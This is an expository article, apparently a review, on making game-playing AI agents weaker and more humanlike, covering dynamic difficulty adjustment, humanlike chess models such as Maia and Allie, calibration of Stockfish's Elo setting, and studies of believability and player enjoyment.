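10^(A × (B − v)),

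rounded up and limited to a maximum. In Connect 4, A is 2, B is 1.4 and the maximum is 200.

| Average value v | Simulations per move |
|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | 200 |
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.75 | 20 |
| 1 | 7 |

Raising the agent's fixed budget above 40 simulations hardly improved its Connect 4 rating. AlphaDDA1 therefore plays at almost full strength until v reaches about 0.6, or an 80% chance of winning if draws are ignored.

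AlphaDDA2 weakens its network by switching off randomly chosen units near the output. It switches off more of them as v rises, up to 95%. It calculates v with the full network, so switching off units doesn't distort the estimate.

AlphaDDA3 changes which positions its search favours. If the value v has averaged 0.4, the search favours positions worth −0.4 to offset the earlier lead. It assumes that the opponent's moves will leave the value unchanged.

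The table shows wins, losses and draws for each version in 100 games of Connect 4.

| Opponent | AlphaDDA1 (simulations) | AlphaDDA2 (damage) | AlphaDDA3 (balancing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 2–2–96 | 1–19–80 | 0–72–28 |
| Tree search, 300 simulations | 22–76–2 | 29–67–4 | 0–100–0 |
| Tree search, 100 simulations | 46–54–0 | 55–42–3 | 1–98–1 |
| Minimax | 69–30–1 | 73–27–0 | 0–99–1 |
| Random moves | 98–2–0 | 100–0–0 | 46–49–5 |

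*AlphaDDA* counts 22 wins and 76 losses as a successful adjustment, but at full strength the agent rates about 250 Elo above that opponent, so AlphaDDA1 weakened itself far too much. Average win rates can also hide uneven play. Against the minimax program, AlphaDDA1 won 94% of its games when it moved first and 44% when it moved second. Still, without any information about their opponents, the first two versions gave most of them a real chance of winning, including three programs that were not used to tune the settings. Results in Othello were broadly similar.

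AlphaDDA1 and AlphaDDA2 couldn't play as weakly as a player who moves at random. In Connect 4, AlphaDDA1 never uses fewer than 7 simulations, but even with one simulation the agent was stronger than the random player, because the network still suggests good moves. AlphaDDA3 did get down to the random player's level but lost nearly every game to the other opponents. It gives up its advantage early and then can't recover it.

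AlphaDDA keeps no information between games, so a weak player faces a nearly full-strength agent at the start of each game and gets some help only after falling behind. A loop that carries its setting over from the last game would avoid this, but it takes several games to find the right level.

### Players who lose on purpose

If an agent becomes weaker after winning, players can gain by losing. Gamerboom, a Chinese site about game development, warns that players may well exploit adjustment by playing below their ability. With top culling, a player who deliberately loses ten easy fights lowers the cap by 65%, from 2,000 to about 700, and may then face weaker tactics in a fight that matters. The computer would have to lose about eleven fights to restore the cap. Against an agent that tries to keep both fighters' health equal, a player could stay slightly behind and save the strongest attack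 for the last seconds, when the agent has no time to respond. AlphaDDA is harder to exploit, because the player has to accept a bad position in the same game.

Spronck and colleagues tested a related kind of deception in *Neverwinter Nights*. In a fifth of the fights, the opponent misled the learning team so that random tactics received high fitness and tactics that had worked well received low fitness. The team needed 33 fights on average to pull ahead, compared with 35 when the same opponent didn't mislead it. This suggests that dynamic scripting can withstand some false feedback. However, the team was learning to win, with no limit on its difficulty, so the result doesn't show how well top culling would cope with a player who loses on purpose.

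A developer might try to prevent exploitation by making the agent recover its strength faster than it loses it, but this would also make the game harder for honest players. If the cap rose by 30% after a loss and fell by 10% after a win, it would hold steady only when the agent won about 71% of its fights. A simpler defence is to stop adjusting before important fights and use a level based on a long record of play.

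Spronck and colleagues recommended letting players switch difficulty scaling off. Experts may want to face the best tactics the agent can learn, and some players feel that a victory means less if the computer was keeping the game even. Gamerboom adds that players who discover an adjustment they can't disable may resent being looked after. If the game also offers fixed difficulty levels, a switch removes much of the reason to lose on purpose, since a player who wants an easier opponent can select one.

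## How can weak play be made to resemble human play?

An agent can win half its games against someone and still play moves that no person would choose. To make weak play more natural, researchers have trained networks to predict the moves of people at a given skill level, and the agent plays the predicted moves.

### Why weakened engines seem unnatural

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured how often a weakened engine picks the move a person played. They collected Lichess games between players of similar rating, in nine bands from 1100 to 1900, and took about 500,000 positions from each band. They tested 15 versions of Stockfish, each with a different limit on search depth, on these positions.

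Versions of Stockfish with different depth caps matched between 33% and 41% of the human moves. Every version matched players rated 1900 more often than players rated 1100, and one of the strongest versions was the best predictor for almost any group of players. A low depth cap therefore did not make Stockfish play like a weak human. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tried versions of Leela Chess Zero saved before it had finished training. These matched fewer moves than the finished program, whose best result was 46%.

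Choosing worse moves at random makes a program's play even less like a human's. Chen and colleagues tested the softmax choice over visit counts on human chess games. For players rated 1000 to 1199, their tree search program matched 41.9% of the players' moves at full strength and 30.7% when softmax choice weakened it to the players' level.

Adding random errors to an engine can make it match human moves less often. Suppose people at some level play an engine's first choice in 45% of positions, and its second, third and fourth choices in 20%, 10% and 5%. An engine that always plays its first choice matches 45% of their moves. An engine that picks among the four with equal probability matches (45 + 20 + 10 + 5) / 4 = 20%. Even weak players find many good moves, such as simple recaptures, and an engine that errs at random misses some of these without making the players' own mistakes. But part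 of the drop comes from the measure itself, because random choice lowers the match rate even if the engine chooses each move exactly as often as people do.

### Maia

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's alternative was Maia, a set of nine networks with an AlphaZero-style design. Each learned from 12 million human games in one rating band. For every position, the network gives each move a probability P, and training reduces the loss

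−ln P(the move the person played).

The loss is 0.51 if the network gave the move the human played a probability of 0.60, and 3.00 if it gave that move 0.05. The average loss over many games is lowest when the probabilities equal the real frequencies, so if 60% of players rated 1500 would take a pawn, the network should learn to give that move 0.60. Maia plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, based on the current position and the last six moves by each side, without searching.

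The table shows the group of players that each program predicted best.

| Program | Best match rate | Rating of those players |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Maia 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

Every Maia network predicted the moves of players rated between 1100 and 1900 better than any version of Stockfish or Leela did. Each network was also most accurate for players near its own rating, which matters more to a developer who wants to offer a choice of levels.

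McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained another network to predict whether a person's next move would be a blunder, which they defined as a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. A developer could use such a network to find positions where a human would be likely to blunder.

### One network for every rating

Because the nine Maia networks were trained separately, their predictions can be inconsistent from one rating level to the next. They might predict that players rated 1300 will solve a problem, players rated 1400 will blunder and players rated 1500 will solve it. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes the position and both players' ratings as input. The network stores a list of learned numbers for each rating band and uses it to weight the features of the position. It was trained on 169 million games, including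 many between players of unequal strength.

Tang and colleagues found that the predicted probability of the correct move rose with every step up in rating in 27% of positions for Maia-2 and 1% for the original Maia. Changing the player's rating altered Maia-2's predicted move up to 22% of the time, and changing the opponent's rating altered it up to 6%. On Lichess, people asked for a rematch 41.2% of the time after playing Maia-2 and 40.3% after playing Maia. Better prediction therefore made little difference to whether people wanted another game, though the experiment didn't include a weakened engine for comparison.

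Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3, which they published in 2026, on blitz games (fast games of a few minutes per player). It uses their Chessformer design, which processes the board as 64 separate squares and learns how the squares relate through the movement of the pieces. It also sees the previous seven positions, which improved its predictions substantially. Maia-3 represents a rating k as a blend of two learned lists of numbers, one for a very weak player and one for a very strong one:

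(5000 − k)/5000 × weak + k/5000 × strong.

A rating of 1500 is thus 70% weak and 30% strong, and the network can represent ratings between those it has seen.

Monroe and colleagues used a test set of 884,049 blitz positions that Zhang, Jacob and colleagues compiled for their program, Allie, in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024). The next table shows the results beside those from Tang and colleagues' test. Results within each column can be compared fairly, but the two columns use different positions.

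| Program | Tang and colleagues' test | Zhang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 3 | 38.4% | – |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 40.4% | – |
| Leela, best of three versions | 44.5% | – |
| Maia | 51.4% (Maia 1500) | 51.6% (nearest rating) |
| Maia-2 | 53.3% | 52.0% |
| Allie, without search | – | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | – | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | – | 57.1% |

Maia-2 learned from rapid games, which are slower than blitz, so the second test may understate its accuracy. No program can get close to 100%, because the same person doesn't always play the same move in the same position. The largest gain came from training on human games at all, which put Maia 11 percentage points ahead of Stockfish in the left-hand column. Six years of further work added 5.5 points, the gap between Maia and Maia-3 in the right-hand column.

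### Adding search without losing the resemblance

A network that copies strong players without searching tends to play worse than they do, because strong players calculate. But when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave Maia a short tree search, the rate at which it matched human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, because the search kept finding good moves that people at the level it imitates overlook.

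Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found a way to combine the two. (This is a different group from the Jacob and colleagues who interviewed game developers.) Their agent plays each move with a probability proportional to

human probability × exp(value / λ),

where the human probability comes from a network like Maia, the value comes from search, and λ sets how closely the agent follows people. The human probabilities serve as the base distribution, the reference pattern from which the agent may not stray far.

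We can reuse the three moves from the first game tree, with their values after search, and assume that most players at the chosen level would take the pawn.

| Move | Human probability | Value | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: take a pawn | 60% | 0.20 | 54% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| B: guard the king | 15% | 0.50 | 18% | 55% | 99% |
| C: advance | 25% | 0.40 | 28% | 34% | 1% |

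With λ = 0.1, the three weights are 0.60 × e² = 4.43, 0.15 × e⁵ = 22.26 and 0.25 × e⁴ = 13.65. They add up to 40.34, so the agent plays B with probability 22.26 / 40.34, or 55%. At λ = 1 the agent plays almost like the humans, and at λ = 0.02 it nearly always plays the best move.

Move A is four times as popular as B, so under the formula the two are equally likely when B's value is higher by λ × ln 4, which is 0.14 at λ = 0.1 and 1.39 at λ = 1. The values are chances of winning, which can't differ by more than 1, so at λ = 1 B is always less likely than A.

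This rule is the best solution to a particular objective, which is to maximise

average value − λ × KL divergence.

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the agent's probabilities p are from the human probabilities h. It is the sum of p × ln(p/h) over all the moves, and is zero if p and h are identical. The second term is called a KL penalty, and developers of language models use one too. At λ = 0.1, an agent that copies the humans exactly averages 0.295 and has no penalty. An agent that always plays B averages 0.50, but a penalty of 0.19 reduces this to 0.31. The mixture in the table averages 0.43, and a penalty of 0.06 reduces this to 0.37, which is still higher than the other two results.

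Jacob, Wu and colleagues used the exact rule in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. A network trained on human games predicted 63.6% of human moves, but two copies of it playing together scored only 8.8 on average. Search with no penalty raised the score to 20.2 and cut the accuracy to 25.3%. With λ = 10, the agents predicted human moves about as well as the network did and scored 15.2. (Here λ is larger because the values are in points.)

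In chess and Go, ordinary Monte Carlo tree search does approximately this, but it measures the divergence in the opposite direction. If the prior P in its formula comes from a network trained on human games, a larger constant c keeps the search closer to human play. The table shows how well such networks predicted moves with 50 simulations per move.

| Players | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
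|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

A little search improves the predictions, and the benefit grows with the players' rating. Giving the search too much freedom makes them worse, which may explain the earlier failure with Maia. With some settings, the predictions improved and the agent also won over 90% of games against the same network without search, a gap of about 380 Elo. A developer who wants an opponent for beginners therefore gains almost no realism from search and may end up with a much stronger agent.

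### Steering the search towards a rank

Chen and colleagues' method, SE-MCTS, adjusts the search to play at a particular rank. It starts with a strength estimator, a network that gives each move in a position a score β. During training, the network scores seven moves from each rank and averages the scores. The Bradley–Terry model then treats each rank as a player with strength e^β, where β is the rank's average score, and the network is trained to predict that stronger ranks beat weaker ones. If two ranks average 1.2 and 0.2, for example, the model gives the first a 73% chance of beating the second.

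To find a player's rank, the estimator averages the scores of all the moves in some of their games and picks the rank with the nearest average. With 11 ranks of Go players, from 3–5 kyu (intermediate amateurs) to 9 dan (the highest rank on the site), it was right over 80% of the time after 15 games and within one rank nearly 80% of the time after a single game. A network trained simply to classify the ranks was right only 49% of the time after 100 games. Because the estimator works from game records, a program could choose a suitable level before its first game against someone. An earlier method that adjusts the strength index z after each result takes about 20 games to settle.

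SE-MCTS then subtracts a penalty from the prior in the search formula and follows the move with the largest value of

Q + c × (P − c₁ × δ) × √N / (1 + n),

where δ is the difference between the target rank's score and the average score of the moves explored after this one, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and c₁ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose c₁ is 0.3, and two moves have priors of 0.40 and 0.30 and differences of 0.8 and 0.1. The brackets come to 0.16 and 0.27, so the search now favours the second move, which is more typical of the target rank.

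The search tries moves that people never play, so the estimator has to score them too. Chen and colleagues therefore took real positions, replaced the human move with a random legal one and labelled the result as an extra rank below all the others. Without this rank, the program won at most 6% of its games against their standard opponent, whichever level they set. With it, the win rate ranged from 73.6% at the 9-dan setting down to 4% at the lowest.

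SE-MCTS matched 51.33% of human moves in Go, compared with 42.56% for softmax choice. However, the same program matched 50.35% with no strength adjustment, and its network had learned from human games. SE-MCTS's main achievement is weakening the program without the usual loss of resemblance to human play. The version without the extra rank matched even more moves, 52.87%, but couldn't control its strength at all, so a high match rate doesn't guarantee that an agent plays at the right level.

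### Thinking time, engine scores and written requests

Allie also copies how long people think and when they resign. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 91 million blitz games, much like a language model but with moves in place of words. It predicts the next move, the time a person would spend on it and the result of the game. Resigning is one of the moves it can predict.

Allie sets the number of simulations in its search in proportion to the predicted thinking time. At 10 simulations per second, for example, it would run 10 for a recapture that takes people one second and 120 for a decision that takes them twelve. Zhang and colleagues set the rate so that the average was 50 simulations per move. They tested several versions in 7,483 games against 2,412 people rated from 1000 to 2600. With this adaptive search, Allie's strength differed from its opponents' by 49 Elo on average, a gap at which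 the stronger player scores about 57% instead of 50%. Versions with no search, or with the same amount for every move, had much larger gaps. Search raised the match rate by only 0.2 percentage points, so its main benefit was helping Allie keep up with strong opponents.

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) adds chess-engine evaluations to an existing network's predictions of human moves. An unmodified Maia-3 network proposes the 16 moves a person is most likely to play, and Stockfish scores only those. A small network then raises or lowers Maia-3's score for each move. Its adjustments start at zero, so before training Matilda makes the same predictions as Maia-3.

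In blitz games by players rated over 3000, Matilda raised the match rate from 60.1% to 66.1%. The gain was greatest where Maia-3's first choice had a tactical flaw that the human avoided, which suggests that Matilda is modelling calculation. Below 2800 it hardly improved on Maia-3, but Carlson supplied engine scores for few of those positions and for none below 2500. So the result doesn't show whether engine scores would help predict weaker players' moves. Jacob, Wu and colleagues' figures suggest that any benefit would be small.

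*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) lets the user set the level with a written request, such as one for a 1400-rated player who opens with the Sicilian Defence. Siu and Istead added a second network to a strong Leela network, which they left unchanged. The second network takes the request as input and makes corrections at each layer of the first. They trained these corrections on human games paired with descriptions built from over 2,000 templates. The predicted moves change smoothly as the requested rating changes, and UniMaia's accuracy is competitive with that of programs that take the rating as a number.

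### Better than the people it copies

A program that always plays the most likely human move can be stronger than the humans it imitates. Suppose that 70% of players at some level find the one sound move in a position, and the rest divide equally among ten blunders. Each blunder has a probability of only 3%, so the program always plays the sound move. Jacob, Wu and colleagues report that, for this reason, the weakest Maia networks seem to outplay the people they imitate. Maia 1900, by contrast, plays well below the level of players rated 1900 in all but the fastest games, because it can't calculate as they do.

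The usual remedy is to pick moves at random according to the predicted probabilities, so that the agent blunders in 30% of such positions, as people do. A developer can also raise the probabilities to a power, as the strength index z does with visit counts. In this example, squaring them cuts the blunder rate from 30% to under 2%.

Choosing moves at random according to the network's predicted probabilities makes small errors in those predictions matter more. If the network wrongly gives each of 30 absurd moves a probability of 0.1% on every turn, the agent will play one of them about once in a forty-move game. Dropping all moves below a minimum probability would prevent this, but it would also remove some rare mistakes that people really make.

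### No player in particular

A network trained on thousands of people learns their collective habits. If half the players at a given skill level would attack on the left and half on the right, an agent that samples each move separately may start one attack and then switch to the other. Giving the network earlier positions as input helps it continue a plan, but it still has no consistent style from one game to the next.

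Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, adapted Maia-2 to individual players. They trained it on a varied set of players with long records, then started from the most similar of these for each new person and adjusted from there. With 20 games from a player, the match rate rose from 51.4% to 53.2%. Earlier work had needed 5,000 games per person for a similar gain, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many. Carlson's style settings for individual players added only 0.2 percentage points among those rated over 3000. Either a player's rating already accounts for most of what anyone can predict, or these methods still miss much of what makes a player distinctive.

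### Mistakes missing from the data

Copying can reproduce only the kinds of mistake that the training games contain. The training data for most of these programs excludes moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock, so the programs don't learn how people blunder in a time scramble. Maia's lowest rating band is 1100, and Maia-2 puts everyone below about 1000 in one group, although a complete beginner and a player rated 950 make very different errors. At the highest ratings, the data can contain the wrong kinds of mistake. Before Carlson filtered them out, computer programs and accounts flagged for breaking Lichess's rules made up at least 76% of the data for ratings over 3000.

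The networks are also less reliable in unfamiliar positions. Allie's first choice of move was always legal in real games, but when Zhang and colleagues tested it on games of random moves, its first choice was illegal in 3.4% of positions where the king was in check. A person who deliberately plays strange moves could therefore face an opponent that no longer plays like a human.

Even in ordinary games, Maia and Maia-2 predict bad moves less accurately than good ones. If Romstad is right that practical strength depends mainly on a player's worst moves, then these models are least accurate on the moves that most affect strength.

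A studio with a new game has no records of human play to copy. Chen and colleagues suggest treating successive versions of a self-taught program as the ranks. This could give their estimator a scale of strength, but the agent would learn the mistakes of half-trained programs. In McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's tests, an early version of Leela matched at most 26% of human moves, fewer than Stockfish matched with a one-ply search.

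## How is a weakened agent tested?

The usual first test of a weakened agent is to play it against other programs and calculate its rating. Chess developers have done this most thoroughly, because users want to choose an opponent by its Elo rating.

### Stockfish's Elo setting

In July 2019 Stockfish gained an option called UCI_Elo, which converts a requested rating into a Skill Level, the setting that makes the engine choose worse moves. The developers first allowed fractional levels because whole levels were too coarse, with the step from level 10 to 11 worth about 143 Elo (VandeVondele, 2019, *Dev Builds » 20190701-1207*).

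VandeVondele (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247*, then tested the conversion in a tournament of 9,696 games among 17 settings from 1375 to 2837 and two independent engines, goldfish and sungorus. Each side had 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. Game results determine only the differences between ratings, so one player's rating has to be fixed as an anchor. VandeVondele fixed goldfish at 2000, roughly its rating on CCRL, a list that rates chess programs from their games against each other.

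| Rating set | Rating measured | Margin of error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1375 | 1407 | ±52 | +32 |
| 1831 | 1829 | ±42 | −2 |
| 2289 | 2290 | ±28 | +1 |
| 2471 | 2515 | ±38 | +44 |
| 2562 | 2605 | ±39 | +43 |
| 2837 | 2792 | ±51 | −45 |

Fifteen of the 17 settings matched their measured ratings within the margin of error. The other two, 2471 and 2562, fell slightly outside it, although VandeVondele reported that every setting matched. If these are the usual 95% margins, chance alone would produce about one miss among 17 settings, so the conversion still looks sound.

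The anchor is less reliable. VandeVondele warned that the test was mostly about internal consistency and called the link to CCRL "a bit weak". Goldfish and sungorus finished about 200 points apart, but their CCRL ratings were 300 apart. Anchoring the scale to sungorus instead of Goldfish would have raised every rating by about 95 points, and the 1375 setting would have measured about 1500. The tournament results don't show which anchor is better.

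The conversion also went out of date as Stockfish improved. In a forum thread started by chesskobra (2023), *skill levels of engines Stockfish, Igel, Phalanx, Crafty*, JoAnn Peeler reported having to set Stockfish 15.1 to about 2150, and another engine, Komodo Dragon, to 2650, to get play at a 2700 level on CCRL. The developer of a third engine, Arasan, replied that such settings shouldn't be expected to agree, because each engine's strength is limited in a different way.

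Stockfish's developers have since replaced the formula. The 2026 source code of Stockfish bases it on games against several versions of an engine called Stash, and the range now runs from 1320 to 3190. According to Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, the calibration games allowed 120 seconds plus one second per move. The change was large:

| Rating set | Skill Level in Stockfish 15.1 | Skill Level in the 2026 code |
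|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| 2500 | 13.3 | 6.8 |

The new formula supports Peeler's complaint. It converts 2700 to level 8.9, close to the 8.5 that the old formula gave for Peeler's 2150. Someone who plays against the 2500 setting and updates the program will face an opponent that deliberately makes larger mistakes than before, although the displayed number is the same.

### Ratings against people

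The CCRL Blitz list (2026) covers almost two million games between 2,782 programs, with no human players. Kaufman (2021), in *Stockfish 13 crushed and other 1500 elo engines*, pointed out that Stockfish's levels are based on these ratings and not on tests with humans, whereas Komodo Dragon's are meant to match human ratings.

In the same thread, the programmer Marcel Vanthoor said that engines rated 1200 to 1300 often felt much stronger than a human rated 1200. He passed on a rule of thumb for converting between the scales:

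human rating = 0.7 × CCRL rating + 840.

By Vanthoor's figures, CCRL and human ratings agree at 2800, but a program rated 1200 on CCRL would play like a person rated 1680. A 400-point lead on CCRL becomes 280 points against people, which lowers the stronger side's expected score from 0.91 to 0.83. Vanthoor gave no evidence for the exact figures, so a developer shouldn't rely on them, but they fit Laskos's view that rating gaps between programs overstate the gaps people would notice.

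An agent's mistakes can also hurt it more against some opponents than others. Suppose an agent leaves a piece undefended once a game. Another engine will take the piece every time, but a beginner might overlook it in half the games. The agent will then score better against beginners than its engine rating predicts. But a person who plays the agent repeatedly can learn its habits, which the engines in a rating tournament don't do.

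Developers of engine rating lists once tried to keep them in line with human ratings. Contributors to De Billoëz's thread recalled that the developers of the Swedish list SSDF made many such corrections in its early years, including a 49-point cut in 1985, because engine ratings tend to drift upwards. At full strength, top engines are now too strong for this. According to the Stockfish FAQ, placing one on a human scale would require a person to play it until they had at least a few wins and draws.

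A weakened agent doesn't have this problem, since people beat it regularly. Its developers can let it play rated games online, as Zhang and colleagues did with Allie. They still have to state the time limit, because people make more mistakes in fast games. The chess computer CT800 adjusts its strength by up to 50 Elo in either direction to allow for this. Its developer, Althoff, admitted in *UCI_Elo* that the scale as a whole "isn't really calibrated to anything". The scale starts from a score of about 2100 in standard tests of chess computers, and he meant it only to let weaker players have fun.

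### Same rating, different mistakes

Even an accurate rating describes only an agent's results, not how it plays. Suppose a steady agent and an erratic agent each score 50% against the same chess opponent, in games of 40 moves per side. The steady agent makes small mistakes on most moves. The erratic agent plays perfectly, except that in half its games it gives away its queen, worth 900 hundredths of a pawn, and loses.

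| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score against this opponent | 50% | 50% |
| Average loss per move | 11 points | 11 points |
| Share of moves that lose more than three pawns | 0% | 1.25% |
| Worst mistake | 30 points | 900 points |

Neither the rating nor the average loss per move, which many chess programs report, can distinguish these agents. A developer has to look at the largest errors, for instance by counting the moves that lose the equivalent of more than three pawns and comparing the total with that of human players at the same rating.

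Testing the agents against opponents of different strengths would also expose the erratic one. By the Elo formula, both agents should score about 9% against an opponent rated 400 points higher. The erratic agent would still win nearly half its games, because it plays perfectly in them and the opponent's extra strength doesn't help until the agent loses its queen. A rating from one group of opponents is therefore a poor guide to how such an agent will do against another.

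Some users choose opponents on this basis. chesskobra started the thread on skill levels to find engines between 1800 and 2200 that didn't give away pieces at random after playing strongly for most of a game.

### An even score

Agents that adjust to their opponents usually aim for an even contest, which Spronck and colleagues defined as 45 to 55 wins in 100. An average near the target can hide one-sided games. Demediuk and colleagues report that the fighting-game agent ROSAS finished 9 health points behind human players on average, but its median deficit was 15 points. Some large wins pulled the average closer to even.

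"Even" can also mean either that the scores are close or that both sides win equally often. Cutting and colleagues built a board game, *Explorers vs Owls*, in which two sides collect coins, and programmed the agent to aim for a particular difference between the final scores. When it aimed for a draw, it came very close on average, with a mean margin of 0.06 coins in its favour and a median margin of one coin. But players lost 63% of those games and won only 13%, because losing by one coin still counts as a loss. A developer who checked only the margins would call these games even.

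Strategy games have no obvious margin between the sides to measure during play. In *Real-time challenge balance in an RTS game using rtNEAT*, Olesen, Yannakakis and Hallam devised a measure for *Globulation 2* by combining six quantities, including the number of warriors, their training and how aggressively a side plays. They then evolved neural networks to keep the agent's total close to its opponent's. The agent played against scripted programs, which the researchers assumed could stand in for people. They acknowledged that the six quantities might not all make the game more challenging, and that only tests with human players could settle this. They also noted that several earlier papers on adjusting difficulty, including work on dynamic scripting, reported no player surveys.

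### Agreement with human moves

The match rate penalises an agent for varying its play as people do. Suppose a player attacks on the left in 60% of similar positions and on the right in 40%. An agent that always attacks on the left matches 60% of the player's moves, while an agent that chooses each side as often as the player does matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%.

Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, made this criticism and proposed comparing the whole pattern of moves instead. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the proportions of each kind of move by the player and the agent, and M is the average of the two, it equals

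½ KL(P from M) + ½ KL(Q from M),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with nothing in common. In the example, M is 80% left and 20% right. The agent that always attacks on the left has a divergence of 0.24 from the player, and the agent that copies the player's proportions has a divergence of 0. The order of the two agents is now reversed.

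In real chess almost every position is different, so Sogliuzzo and colleagues had to group similar moves before counting them. They described each move by the board before and after it, which takes 2,304 numbers. A neural network compressed these to 128 numbers, and a second method reduced those to two, placing each move on a flat map. They divided the map into a 15-by-15 grid and counted the moves in each square.

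The measure was tested on 16 leading players of the twentieth century, including Fischer and Kasparov. A fifth of each player's games were set aside and compared with the rest. As expected, the two sets were similar. Sets of games by the same player diverged by at most 0.069, while sets by different players diverged by at least 0.101. Maia-2, the network that predicts human moves at a given rating, was then adapted to each player.

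| Agent | Moves matched | Average divergence from the player |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Maia-2 adapted to the player | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| Adapted Maia-2 with tree search | 26.3% | 0.101 |
| The player's own other games | – | 0.046 |

The two measures give very different results for search. Sogliuzzo and colleagues suggest that the agent with search makes moves in the player's style even when it doesn't choose the player's exact move. They also say that search and compression may smooth the patterns and make them look more alike than they are.

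The second explanation should be taken seriously. A fall of 19 percentage points is far larger than the 5 to 10 that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg saw when they added search to Maia. The agent's average divergence of 0.101 is also no smaller than the divergence between the two most similar players in the study, even though the agent chose moves in positions from the player's own games, which should have made it easier to resemble the player. The criticism of match rates is sound, but the new measure still needs to be compared with simpler ones, such as how often the agent and the player blunder or which openings they choose.

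Neither measure shows how strong the agent is. Chen and colleagues' strength estimator, which estimates a player's rank from their moves, could measure that.

### Believability

In a believability test, people watch or play against an agent and judge whether it is human. The best-known example in games is the BotPrize, a contest that the computer scientist Philip Hingston first ran in 2008, using the shooter *Unreal Tournament 2004*. Humans and programs fought in the same arena, and in later years the players voted during the fight by shooting each other with a judging gun.

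In 2012 two programs became the first to pass the contest's 50% mark, with judges taking each of them for human about 52% of the time. A team at the University of Texas at Austin built one of them, UT². Programs trained only to win developed inhumanly perfect aim, so the team trained UT² to fight well but made its aim worse when it moved quickly or fired from far away. The other, MirrorBot, imitated the movements of players it met.

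The human contestants scored lower, at about 40%. If the judges had been unable to tell people from programs, the two groups should have scored about the same. The judges seem to have had a mistaken idea of how people play, and the winning programs fitted it better than real people did. A program can therefore raise its believability score by meeting judges' expectations without behaving more like a person, so testers need a human score to compare it with.

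Keeping the score even can also conflict with making an agent believable, as it did for the fighting agents in *Monte Carlo tree search based algorithms for dynamic difficulty adjustment*.

### What players enjoy

In *Challenging AI*, 31 people fought three adjusting agents. According to Vang, they also fought an ordinary tree search agent, and rated each opponent from 1 to 5 on how difficult, how enjoyable and how realistic a challenge it was. Of the three adjusting agents, they found ROSAS the most enjoyable and realistic, and found the agent that came closest to an even score the most difficult.

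The researchers had expected the agent closest to 50% to do best. Vang concludes that players want a challenge but also want to win more than half the time. The study can't establish this because the win rates are close together (41% to 51%), the sample is small, and the three agents choose their actions in different ways, so players may have preferred how ROSAS fought rather than how often it lost.

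Cutting and colleagues avoided this last problem by using one agent with three targets, and they registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They assigned 311 people to a version of *Explorers vs Owls* in which the agent aimed to lose by 15 coins, draw, or win by 15. A typical player collected about 30 coins. Each person played two full games and answered seven questions about enjoyment. The players were then told that they had done enough to be paid and could stop or play again.

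| Agent's aim | Games players won | Average enjoyment (out of 49) | Chose to play again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose by 15 | 100% | 39.3 | 20% |
| Draw | 13% | 38.2 | 29% |
| Win by 15 | 6% | 37.5 | 30% |

None of the differences in enjoyment or in playing again was statistically significant. Players in all three groups also felt about equally in control of the game, which suggests that they didn't notice the agent adjusting.

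This is good evidence that an even game has no large advantage in a short session, but smaller effects are possible. The share of people who played again differed by 10 percentage points between the first and last groups, and with about 100 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to 22 points. The players were also paid, and the game was new to them. Because the agent adjusted to each person, they could not see their results improve, and seeing that improvement may be part of why a well-matched opponent is satisfying over weeks of play.

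Cutting and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results. In online chess, people enjoyed games most when the material was nearly equal. In a large study of an online maths game, people played longer the easier it was. A follow-up found that moderate difficulty kept people playing longest, but only if they had chosen the difficulty themselves. This supports letting players choose the difficulty, even when the program could do it for them. Denisova and Cairns (2015) worry in *Adaptation in Digital Games* that an adjusted game may deny players a true sense of challenge.

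Players may also enjoy feeling successful more than an even score. Vang reports another experiment, in which ten people played a turn-based battle game against agents that mixed their best actions with random ones. The agent that acted at random only 30% of the time was too challenging to meet the researchers' definition of balanced, but players reported a strong sense of success against it. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but this agent would have scored poorly if it had been judged on balance alone.

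Questionnaires depend on what people are willing or able to report, so some researchers measure what players do. Tang and colleagues counted requests for a rematch with Maia-2. Roohi, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Game Difficulty and Engagement Using AI Players*, studied the puzzle game *Angry Birds Dream Blast*. They measured a level's difficulty by the share of players who passed it, and engagement by the share who gave up the game, at least for a long time, after trying it. People leave a game for many reasons, so a high quitting rate shows which level a developer should examine but not what is wrong with it.

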